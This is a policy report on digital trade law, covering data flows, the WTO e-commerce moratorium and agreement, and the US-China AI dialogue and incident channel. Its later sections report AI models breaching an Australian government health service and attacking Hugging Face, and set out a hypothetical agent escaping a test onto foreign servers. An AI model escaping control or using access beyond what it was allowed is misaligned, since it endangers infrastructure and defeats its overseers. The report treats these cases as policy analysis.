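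James Bacchus, a former WTO appeals judge, writes in *The Digital Decide* that letting governments judge their own localisation rules, as RCEP does, perhaps reflects China's preference and is an outcome a WTO agreement should avoid. But China did not write RCEP alone. *Opportunities and Challenges for ASEAN and East Asia from the RCEP* describes the text as a compromise between powerful states, and several Southeast Asian governments also wanted room to regulate. Japan, Australia and Singapore accepted it even though they had promised more in the CPTPP.

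China's domestic law follows the same principle, because officials decide which large or sensitive transfers may go ahead. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data" or personal information on more than a million people in a year. For sensitive information, including health records, the threshold is 10,000 people. Smaller transfers of sensitive information generally need a standard contract or a certificate. China's system is less closed than its reputation suggests, because the rules exempted many routine transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel abroad.

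The table shows how close the wording of the treaties is.

| Treaty | Basic rule on data flows | Main exception | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | No party shall "prohibit or restrict" transfers | "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective" | Banned, with no exception in the article |
| CPTPP | Each party "shall allow" transfers | No restrictions "greater than are required to achieve the objective" | Banned, with a public policy exception |
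| EU–Singapore | Five listed restrictions banned | Privacy measures that a party "deems appropriate" | Banned, subject to public policy and privacy |
| RCEP | A party "shall not prevent" transfers | Measures that a party "considers necessary" | Banned, unless a party considers it necessary |

All four treaties favour data flows and discourage localisation, so a country could sign several, and many have. But agreement on the basic rule would mean little if China could decide for itself when to set the rule aside and the United States had to justify doing so to a panel. This difference in discretion is smaller on national security, because the USMCA and the CPTPP also have general security exceptions with the words "it considers necessary". It is larger on ordinary public policy, such as consumer protection or industrial development.

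### Patient records from three countries

Suppose a company in Singapore runs an AI service that reads chest scans. Private clinics in Toronto, Madrid and Shanghai send it scans and patient histories, which its AI model analyses on servers in Singapore. Singapore belongs to the CPTPP with Canada and to RCEP with China, and it has a digital trade agreement with the EU, so a different set of digital trade rules applies to each clinic's records.

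Canada must allow the Toronto clinic to send its records abroad, but it can require the clinic to protect them. If Canada ordered all clinics to keep patient records in the country, Singapore could bring a case, arguing that encryption and strict contracts would protect patients just as well. Canada would have to show that the order went no further than necessary. If the company's servers were in Texas, the USMCA would apply, and a requirement to use local servers would be even harder to defend.

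The Madrid clinic has to follow EU privacy law. The easiest way to send records to Singapore would be under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for it to move there freely. EDRi noted in 2025 that Singapore had no such decision, and criticised its privacy laws and state surveillance. The clinic would need another legal route, such as standard contractual clauses, and would have to check whether Singapore's authorities could access the records. Singapore could hardly challenge these conditions, since the EU may set the privacy rules it deems appropriate. Singapore would have a better case if Spain left clinics no legal way to send records.

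In Shanghai, the clinic would need a security assessment once it had sent records on more than 10,000 patients in a year. Chinese health regulations from 2018 also require medical institutions to keep health data on servers inside China, so the company could receive only a copy. If officials refused permission, Singapore could ask for talks under RCEP. China would decide whether its refusal was necessary, and Singapore could not take the matter to a panel.

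The company might then rent servers in Shanghai and run a second copy of its model there. It could keep its Chinese customers, but it would pay for more equipment and staff, and its engineers in Singapore might be unable to examine the scans the model misread. A large cloud company can afford these costs more easily than a start-up.

The result could change if the clinics were public hospitals. All of these treaties exclude information that a government holds or processes, or that others process on its behalf. In their analysis of the original version of the CPTPP, Kilic and Israel gave health data collected by governments as an example. In countries where the state runs most hospitals, much of the medical data that AI developers want may fall outside the rules on data flows.

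### Why Washington changed its position

For years the United States was the leading advocate of binding rules on data flows, but in October 2023 President Joe Biden's administration withdrew its support at the WTO for proposals on data flows, localisation and source code. According to Digital Watch, it wanted room to regulate large technology companies at home. Congress was considering laws on privacy, competition and AI, and some officials feared that a foreign government could challenge such laws as trade barriers. Critics replied that treaties already had exceptions for legitimate regulation, and that the United States was giving up its influence over the rules.

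The negotiators then dropped all three subjects, saying that members' approaches still differed too much. The American decision removed the proposals' most powerful supporter, but it may not have been the only obstacle. The EU wanted strong protection for privacy law, and China wanted broad freedom to act on security grounds. Even with American support, the negotiators would have had to agree on who judges the exceptions.

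The reversal did not change treaties the United States had already signed. The USMCA's digital rules were still in force and unchanged in October 2026, while the three governments reviewed the agreement, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

Under President Trump, Washington again wants other countries to open their digital markets, mostly through agreements with one country at a time. In October 2025, Malaysia agreed to protect data transfers "across trusted borders" and not to discriminate against American digital services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. It also promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". That phrase could cover a tax that applies to every large company on paper but falls mainly on American ones.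 According to KPMG (2025), Malaysia's government says it can keep its existing service tax on digital services.

The administration uses tariffs to get such promises and to enforce them. The US Trade Representative's 2026 agenda includes possible new investigations of digital services taxes under Section 301, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Policy Agenda Seeks to Double Down on America First Trade Policy*. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that in July President Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies. This approach can win concessions quickly, but a government that accepts American terms to avoid a tariff may drop them when the threat passes and has little reason to promote them as a common norm.

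The United States has also become warier about its own data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts deals that would give companies linked to China access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans. China requires security assessments for health records starting at the same number of people. The two governments justify their rules differently, but both now treat large collections of medical records as a security concern.

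### Freedom to tax and regulate

India and several other developing countries resist rules that would permanently limit how they tax and regulate digital trade, partly out of concern for revenue. A government that once collected duty on imported books, discs and games collects none when people download them, and the loss grows as more trade moves online. Customs duties supply a significant share of tax revenue in many poorer countries, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of a permanent ban on customs duties on digital trade. It says the ban could also prevent duties on AI services.

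The dispute over revenue depends partly on what counts as a "transmission". India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, argued in March 2026 that the WTO's promise not to charge duties on transmissions, which lapsed that month, did not cover the content that people send. The United States said it did. On India's reading, a government could charge duty on a downloaded film while leaving the data connection untaxed.

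Developing countries also want to build their own digital industries. A tariff can protect a young software company from a much larger foreign competitor, and a localisation rule can create demand for local data centres. RCEP gives its poorer members some freedom to use such measures. Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were exempt from its rules on data flows and localisation for the first five years, and all but Vietnam may extend the exemption by three years if necessary.

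Supporters of a duty ban reply that governments can collect the revenue in other ways. A value-added tax applies to foreign and domestic software alike, and the treaties allow it. Stable rules also help small companies in poor countries, which may depend on foreign cloud services to reach customers abroad. A tariff on those services would raise the companies' costs.

A tax on all software sales can raise more than a tariff on imports alone, which answers much of the revenue argument for tariffs. It does not protect new industries, however, because local companies pay it too. American pressure also narrows the choice of taxes. A government that adopts a digital services tax may face an American tariff, though an ordinary value-added tax is less likely to provoke one.

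The benefits of localisation also depend on a country's size. India has enough customers to persuade foreign companies to build data centres there. A company facing the same requirement in Laos might stop offering its service there.

Developing countries do not all want the same thing, and their positions can change. Brazil favoured keeping the WTO promise as a temporary measure. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, India arrived at the March meeting opposed to renewal, then indicated that it would accept two more years in return for concessions on other subjects. This suggests that India may accept temporary limits on digital tariffs if it gets something in return.

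## Which digital trade rules have WTO members agreed?

The WTO's 166 members have had no common promise specific to digital trade since the end of March 2026, when the e-commerce moratorium lapsed after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Under the moratorium, which had applied for most of the previous 28 years, members charged no customs duties on electronic transmissions. At the conference, 66 members, including China and the European Union, moved to apply a broader Agreement on Electronic Commerce (the E-Commerce Agreement) among themselves. The United States did not join them, and within days it launched a duty-free pact with a smaller group.

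### From talks to a treaty text

At a WTO conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017, 71 members agreed to explore rules on e-commerce. They opened formal negotiations in January 2019, led by Australia, Japan and Singapore, according to IISD's *WTO Joint Initiative on E-Commerce State of Play* (2024). The group finished its text on 26 July 2024. By then 91 members had taken part, according to *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*, an assessment by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium.

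The agreement can fairly be called modest, because negotiators dropped provisions on data flows, localisation and source code after the United States reversed its position in 2023. The United States did not sign on to the shorter text either. University of Adelaide's *The New Agreement on Electronic Commerce updates The World Trade Organisation Rulebook* (2024) attributed this at the time to consultations and elections in a handful of countries, including the United States and Indonesia, but the United States still stayed out after its election. Kanth's *WTO* (2026), a report for the Third World Network, a group critical of the agreement, cites unnamed trade envoys who blame sharp differences between the United States and the other participants.

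The participants wanted their text added to the WTO's rulebook, which requires a consensus of all members. In February and again in December 2025, they asked the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, to add it. Other members blocked the request both times.

WTO members must normally treat all other members the same, so a group that wants to favour its own members needs everyone's permission. This consensus rule protects members outside the group. Hinrich Foundation's *What is behind the e-commerce standoff at the WTO* reports that it was unclear which parts of the e-commerce text fell under the existing rules on goods and services, and that the participants avoided specifying this.

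India objects to adding separate agreements to the WTO rulebook, as well as to particular rules. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that in Yaoundé India also refused to admit an agreement on investment, arguing that such additions could erode the WTO's founding principles. It wants members to settle general safeguards before adding any. India also has a practical interest in keeping the consensus rule, because a government that can block a deal on one subject can ask for concessions on another.

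On 28 March 2026, the 66 participating members attached an annex that lets the E-Commerce Agreement operate as a separate treaty until the WTO adopts it, at which point the annex lapses. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, quotes a senior diplomat describing mounting frustration over the blocked requests. By June, a 67th member had joined, and Chile had said it would soon follow.

### What the parties have promised

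In a trade treaty, "shall" creates a duty that another government can enforce. "Shall endeavour" requires only an effort, and it is hard to prove that a government has not tried. The table sorts the main commitments in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), which contains the agreement's full text.

| Strength | Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
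| Binding | Customs duties | Charge none on electronic transmissions between parties |
| Binding | Consumers | Outlaw misleading and fraudulent online selling |
| Binding | Spam | Require consent or an opt-out, or limit spam in another way |
| Binding | Personal data | Have laws that protect the data of people who trade online |
| Binding, unless domestic law provides otherwise | Signatures, contracts, invoices | Do not reject them only because they are electronic |
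| Binding, with exceptions | Customs forms | Publish them online and accept them electronically |
| Encouraged | Cybersecurity | Build up response teams and share information on attacks |
| Encouraged | Government data | Release public data in formats that computers can read |
| Recognised as beneficial | Internet access | Let users reach lawful services of their choice |
| Absent | Data flows, localisation, source code, equal treatment of digital products, AI | None |

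Several of the binding rules give governments more leeway than they appear to. A government may not reject a contract just because the parties made it online, "except in circumstances otherwise provided for under its laws or regulations". A country that legally requires paper for certain kinds of contract can therefore keep that requirement. The rule mainly stops officials and judges from rejecting electronic documents without a legal reason. A footnote on personal data lets a country comply by having separate laws for separate industries, so no country has to copy the EU's general privacy law.

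Poorer members also get more time. A developing country can postpone any provision, including the ban on duties, by up to five years and then by two more. No party can bring a case against a least developed country for the first seven years. These terms probably helped attract members such as Benin, Burkina Faso and Laos.

WTO and OECD researchers estimate that leaving the E-Commerce Agreement unused costs $159 billion in trade a year, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a press release from the three countries that led the talks. Some gain from the agreement is likely because paperless customs and reliable electronic contracts save money, but its size will depend on whether governments carry out the many measures they have only promised to attempt.

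The E-Commerce Agreement adopts the ban on customs duties but none of the other four rules that divide the American, European and Chinese models. It leaves governments free to impose internal taxes, as the earlier treaties generally do, so it does not prevent digital services taxes. The agreement does not mention AI, though its preamble refers to the "safe and responsible development and use of digital technologies". Its general rules still cover AI services because it applies to any government measure affecting trade by electronic means. A Korean firm that sells access to an AI model in Malaysia would benefit from the duty ban and the rules on contracts. But if Malaysia required the firm to store its customers' data locally, Korea could not challenge that requirement under the agreement.

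### The ban on customs duties

Article 11 is the firmest rule in the text. It forbids customs duties on electronic transmissions between a person in one party and a person in another, and it defines a transmission to include its content. This definition rules out India's reading, which allowed duties on the content.

The ban has no end date. The parties must review it in the fifth year after the E-Commerce Agreement takes effect, but it continues unless they agree to change it. The WTO-wide moratorium, by contrast, expired unless every member agreed to renew it. A government that joins the E-Commerce Agreement therefore gives up the bargaining power it had at each renewal, although it can withdraw from the whole treaty on 60 days' notice.

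### Privacy, opt-outs and unfinished business

Article 25 of the E-Commerce Agreement lets a party adopt any measure to protect personal data and privacy, including limits on sending data abroad, as long as its law provides some way to make transfers under generally applicable conditions. The party doesn't have to show that the measure is necessary. The article closely resembles the privacy article in the EU's agreement with Singapore. It has limited use today because the E-Commerce Agreement contains no rule on data flows that a privacy law could violate. If the parties add such a rule later, the EU will already have its exception.

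China could use the exception too, since its standard contracts and security assessments give companies ways to export personal information. A complainant might argue that the conditions are not general because officials have too much discretion in the assessments. China could also rely on the security exception, which the parties took from existing WTO treaties.

Under Article 34, a party can refuse to apply the E-Commerce Agreement to another party, but only when one of them joins. Suppose the United States joined in 2028. China could announce then that it would not apply the rules to American companies, or the United States could do the same to Chinese ones. Each would still owe Japan duty-free treatment but would have no obligations to the other under the agreement. This option makes it easier for rivals to join the same agreement, but using it leaves out the relationship that matters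 most, the one between them.

Article 35 requires a review within two years of entry into force. It also allows new negotiations on subjects left over from the earlier talks and any others the parties raise, so a party could propose rules on data flows or AI. But the parties can adopt an amendment only by consensus. An adopted amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. China, as a party, could therefore block a strong rule on data flows. The United States, like any WTO member, could observe but would have no vote.

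### Counting to 45

The E-Commerce Agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. Under a footnote to Article 29, the EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state, so 18 others are enough once the EU accepts.

The rules need 45 acceptances to take effect, and the original group cannot reach that number without the EU. Its 66 members consist of the EU's 27 and 39 others, which is six short. Adding the 67th member and Chile would raise the total outside the EU to 41, still four short. No other participant can block the rules alone by withholding its acceptance. China's acceptance counts once, the same as Liechtenstein's, so the rules could start without China if the EU and 18 smaller economies accepted them first.

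The E-Commerce Agreement had not entered into force by early December 2026. In June, Singapore's ambassador, Tan Hung Seng, called mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target" for reaching 45 acceptances. Switzerland will not be among the first to accept, since its government opened a public consultation on the text in October that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*. A public count of the acceptances so far is hard to find. The WTO's Director-General has to notify the parties of each one but does not have to publish a total.

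### How the moratorium lapsed

Members had usually renewed the moratorium at each conference. The last renewal, in 2024, ran until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

The United States went to Yaoundé wanting to make the moratorium permanent. When many members refused, it asked for at least ten years, then settled for about four in the final hours, as Kanth reported in April. The Jamaican minister in charge of the talks drafted a compromise that would have extended the moratorium to 31 December 2030. Members would meanwhile have gathered evidence on the moratorium's effects in poorer countries and tried to agree on what it covered. Brazil and Türkiye insisted on a two-year extension, the usual length.

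Brazil pointed to AI and 3D printing as reasons for caution. A customer who once imported a machine part and paid duty on it may soon download the design and print the part at home. Nobody knows how much trade will move online this way, so it is reasonable to look again after two years. It was equally reasonable for companies planning an investment to want longer.

Accounts differ on who caused the failure. The countries that later joined the American pact said the 2030 date "worked for nearly all WTO Members". An Asian envoy told Kanth that the Jamaican minister's draft included only the American demand. In GTR's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*, Chris Southworth of the International Chamber of Commerce's British branch blamed the United States and India. By the last night, the United States and Brazil were less than three years apart, but neither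 would close the gap.

The way the WTO runs its conferences made agreement harder. Cameroon, the host, later observed that most ministers leave after about two days, before decision-making begins, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). Members had also tied the moratorium to a plan for reforming the WTO, and they agreed on neither in Yaoundé.

The lapse allows governments to introduce tariffs, unless another treaty forbids it, but does not impose any itself. Most exporters have probably noticed no difference yet. The moratorium also lapsed at the Seattle conference in 1999, and members restored it two years later. Restoring it may be harder this time, because the United States has already started to build an alternative.

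### The American duty-free pact

On 2 April the United States and 22 other members promised not to charge duties on electronic transmissions among themselves. The group included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Mexico and Taiwan. This promise lasted until the General Council meeting in early May. Nineteen members then replaced it with a similar promise that took effect on 8 May, according to SUFE's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14* (2026). The second promise has no stated end date, and other members may join.

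Joseph Barloon, the American ambassador to the WTO, said that the United States would not wait for every member to agree before helping its businesses, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. Business groups welcomed the pact but saw its limits. John Denton, head of the International Chamber of Commerce, called it a temporary fix. The pact is a short statement on a single subject, whereas the E-Commerce Agreement is a full treaty with its own procedure for disputes and appeals.

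The General Council has since made no progress on the moratorium. In July the EU told the council that it "deeply regrets" the failure to extend the moratorium, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026). The American-led group promoted its pact again on 1 September. The council met on 5 and 6 October and took no decision, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: wars, energy prices and constantly changing tariffs are taking up governments' attention, and the WTO is a low priority for them.

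### The argument over using the WTO's name and staff

The E-Commerce Agreement is outside the WTO rulebook but still relies on the WTO. The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, is its depositary, so she keeps the official text and receives the acceptances. The WTO Secretariat is to provide staff support, and a committee of the parties will report to the General Council every year.

India and Pakistan put these arrangements on the General Council's agenda in July. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes the long debate that followed. Pakistan objected that a group had enlisted the Director-General and the Secretariat without consulting the other members, after those members had declined to adopt the text. It did not object to the content. India asked about the arrangements' institutional basis and warned that they could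 set a precedent. Brazil and the United States, which normally support agreements among part of the membership, also questioned the status of this one. The American delegation said it "is not a WTO agreement".

China and Singapore defended the arrangements. The participants can point to Article 3, under which the E-Commerce Agreement creates no rights or duties for members that have not accepted it. The Secretariat had argued in June that international treaty law allowed the Director-General to act as depositary and that nothing in the WTO's founding treaty prevented it. Okonjo-Iweala made a similar case in July but also urged the participants to settle their position with the other members. Australia, Japan and Singapore circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September.

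The dispute continued after the replies. According to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026), the United States argued in October that the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary because the request to add the text to the rulebook had been blocked, and the EU disagreed. India had circulated a paper on safeguards for plurilateral agreements, which suggests that it might accept some of these agreements on the right terms.

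The participants have the better argument on the depositary, since keeping a document and counting acceptances imposes nothing on outsiders. Their case is weaker on staff and money. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO’s institutional sanctity*, objects that the Director-General is committing the WTO's resources to an agreement that is not the WTO's. All members pay for the Secretariat, including those that opposed bringing the text into the WTO, whether by objecting or by staying silent. The trade law academic Jane Kelsey adds that if groups can use the WTO's services without its consent, they will have little reason to seek consensus. Powerful members would gain most because they can most easily assemble a group.

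The United States can hardly object to a group of members going ahead alone. Before Yaoundé, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer promoted "interim plurilaterals", which he described as voluntary, temporary agreements that could proceed without full consensus, and the American pact fits that description. The United States can still draw a distinction, since its pact doesn't need a depositary or a committee.

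### China in one pact, the United States in the other

The two pacts contain almost the same promise on duties, and both define an electronic transmission, in the same words, to include its content. America's closest trading partners evidently saw no need to choose between the pacts. Of the 23 members that signed the American statement in April, 15 had joined the interim arrangements for the E-Commerce Agreement five days earlier, including Japan, Britain, South Korea, Australia and Singapore.

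A disagreement over tariffs on software therefore doesn't easily explain the split. The United States spent most of its effort in Yaoundé on a permanent ban on them, and Article 11 comes close to giving it one with a large part of the world. Envoys who spoke to Kanth found the US absence puzzling. The United States may object to other parts of the text, or may prefer deals it can negotiate and enforce one country at a time.

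China's membership shows that it will accept binding digital trade rules, and a procedure for settling disputes, alongside American allies. It is weaker evidence that China would accept demanding rules. The E-Commerce Agreement does not limit China's controls on data exports, and its article on internet access only recognises the benefits of access to "lawful" services, which Chinese law can define. While the United States argues with the Director-General over paperwork, Wang Wentao, China's commerce minister, has said he hopes the WTO will play a greater role in shaping digital trade rules. Because the agreement demands little, China can support that goal without conceding much.

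Membership in the two pacts does not divide neatly by technology sphere either. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which together have well over 1.5 billion people, joined neither pact in the spring and remain free to put duties on digital imports. Neither pact obliges the United States and China to keep each other's software duty-free.

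## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

Although the United States and China joined separate pacts on digital trade, they have dealt directly with each other on the dangers of AI. By early December 2026, their leaders had set up a dialogue on AI, agreed to open an incident channel and affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The American side says they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these commitments is a treaty, and the published text on the dialogue and the channel is only a few sentences long.

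### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the poor result on mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

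Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his policy conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement is therefore weak evidence that they would accept limits they did not already want.

An American company's model helped to restart the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic did not release the model publicly but gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

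According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting China. They then began to worry that American firms could develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. This gave Beijing its own reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

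President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Bessent said afterwards that discussions on a protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors would probably start within four to eight weeks. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. The evidence for an AI agreement in May therefore consists of separate remarks by officials. The talks took about four months to begin.

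### New York and Washington

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who runs economic policy, in New York. The American side proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times article *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

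Bessent and He were similar in rank, unlike the delegations in Geneva. But neither is an AI specialist, and they discussed AI in the same round of talks as tariffs. If the AI dialogue stays inside the trade mechanism, a tariff dispute could interrupt it.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts.

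| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

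*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording is harmless as long as American officials use "super intelligence" as another name for AI, as Trump does. It could cause trouble if a later administration took the phrase literally and limited the channel to systems more capable than people. If an ordinary model then disabled a power station, Beijing would treat it as an incident for the channel, but Washington might not.

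The two texts differ less on timing. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the New York meeting as the first.

The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but the militaries would need to talk if one mistook an AI accident for an attack.

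Both leaders described the AI agreement modestly. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and together guard against "misuse or malicious use" of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

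### Shenzhen and the missing November exchange

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out Washington's aims for the next exchange, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. China's public summary did not list these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out, so Beijing may not have accepted them as the agenda.

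It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it. Officials met by video on 13 November, but for the first session of a new trade council, which discussed tariffs, according to China Economic Net's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). The governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange. If officials held a separate session, its participants and results remain unconfirmed.

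The day after the Shenzhen conversation, Bessent said on American television that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional weapons.

In the same interview, however, Bessent described a narrower promise, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A single armed drone that chose and struck a target by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Since the details come from Bessent, Beijing may understand the commitment differently.

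Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their countries' trade truce, and Bessent mentioned no plan for AI. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new promise in Miami is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the whole group.

### What an incident channel must specify

For a channel to work, officials must know what to report, how quickly and to whom, what they may withhold, and what happens if they are wrong. EconoTimes found no public statement on the threshold for an alert, the staff who would handle it or the steps that would follow.

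In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, outside researchers Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose limiting urgent notices to single events that endanger life or property and need an immediate, large-scale response. Such an event could result from an AI system malfunctioning or behaving unexpectedly, or from someone misusing or tampering with it. Gradual problems, such as a model slowly becoming less reliable, would not count.

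This threshold would keep minor reports from filling the channel, but it might exclude the July attack on Hugging Face, which endangered no lives. The channel could also go unused for years, leaving its staff with no experience of using it. Elmgren and Koh therefore want the two sides to exchange routine information between emergencies. Another proposal, *Incident reporting*, uses a more measurable trigger for one type of event, a disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour.

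The same proposal would give governments 48 hours to send a notice. That is reasonable for a full report but too slow for a first warning about software that can spread in minutes. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries is no quicker, since officials need to give 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. It would be more useful for governments to send a short alert within an hour or two of learning of an incident, and details later.

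The alert should reach someone who can understand it. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing center. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, which has both technical expertise and close links to senior leaders. They prefer civilian agencies because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

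A notice can be brief. *Incident reporting* suggests that it describe the model, the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its effects and the planned follow-up. The sender could withhold the model's weights and code, and probably its full capabilities. It should include the network addresses and other traces that would help the recipient find an intruder, because the warning would be of little use without them.

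The two sides also need rules for false alarms. Officials who expect punishment or public ridicule for a false alarm will wait until they are certain, which may be too late. The sender should be able to withdraw a notice, and the recipient should agree not to treat any notice as an admission of guilt. Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two sides consult after each incident and review what happened. These reviews could also show whether one side was sending so many weak warnings that the other had begun to ignore them.

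### An escaped agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks by itself. An unreleased agent that an American company is testing could find a security flaw, get onto the internet, and within an hour be running on the servers of a company in Guangzhou that schedules deliveries to hospitals. Recent events make this plausible. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a test, and according to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

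On Saturday afternoon in Guangzhou, engineers see an intruder coming from American addresses. They cannot tell whether it is an accident, a criminal or an American intelligence agency. If deliveries stop and officials in Beijing assume it is an intelligence agency, they may order a cyberattack in return.

A warning could prevent this, but the US government must first learn of the escape. California and New York give companies between 24 hours and 15 days to report, and Congress has not yet settled on a federal rule. Washington can't promise Beijing a warning within two hours unless American companies must notify their own government even sooner. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, also sees the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan.

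Suppose the company does call at midnight. An American duty officer tells the Cyberspace Administration that an AI system has escaped from a test, lists the addresses it has reached, and says the company is trying to shut it down. The officer adds that no part of the US government directed the system. Chinese officials pass the addresses to the company in Guangzhou, which disconnects the affected servers.

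The security flaw is harder to handle. If the officer describes it, Chinese hackers could use it against American companies that have not yet fixed it, but saying nothing would leave other Chinese networks exposed. Naming the affected software without explaining how the flaw works would let Chinese companies disconnect it, while giving attackers less help.

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the denial, since a government that had launched an attack might send the same message. Chinese officials could check whether the intruder stopped when the company said it would, and whether it had behaved more like software completing a test than a spy looking for secrets. These checks would offer some reassurance but no proof. Elmgren and Koh would have governments use other channels for clearly hostile acts by states, but in the first hours nobody may know which kind of incident it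 is.

By Monday the company might discover that nothing had escaped and that the Guangzhou company had been using one of its ordinary products. The American side would then withdraw the notice. If Chinese state media had meanwhile presented it as proof of American recklessness, the next duty officer would probably hesitate.

A gang in a third country could download an open-weight Chinese model and use it to disrupt an American port. The Chinese developer might have no way of knowing about the gang's copy, let alone stopping it. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. The rules would work better if whichever government learned of the danger first had to warn the other, regardless of who made the model.

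### The Cold War precedents

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which messages between the leaders had sometimes taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried typed text, which gave translators time and reduced the risk of mishearing, and operators tested it every hour.

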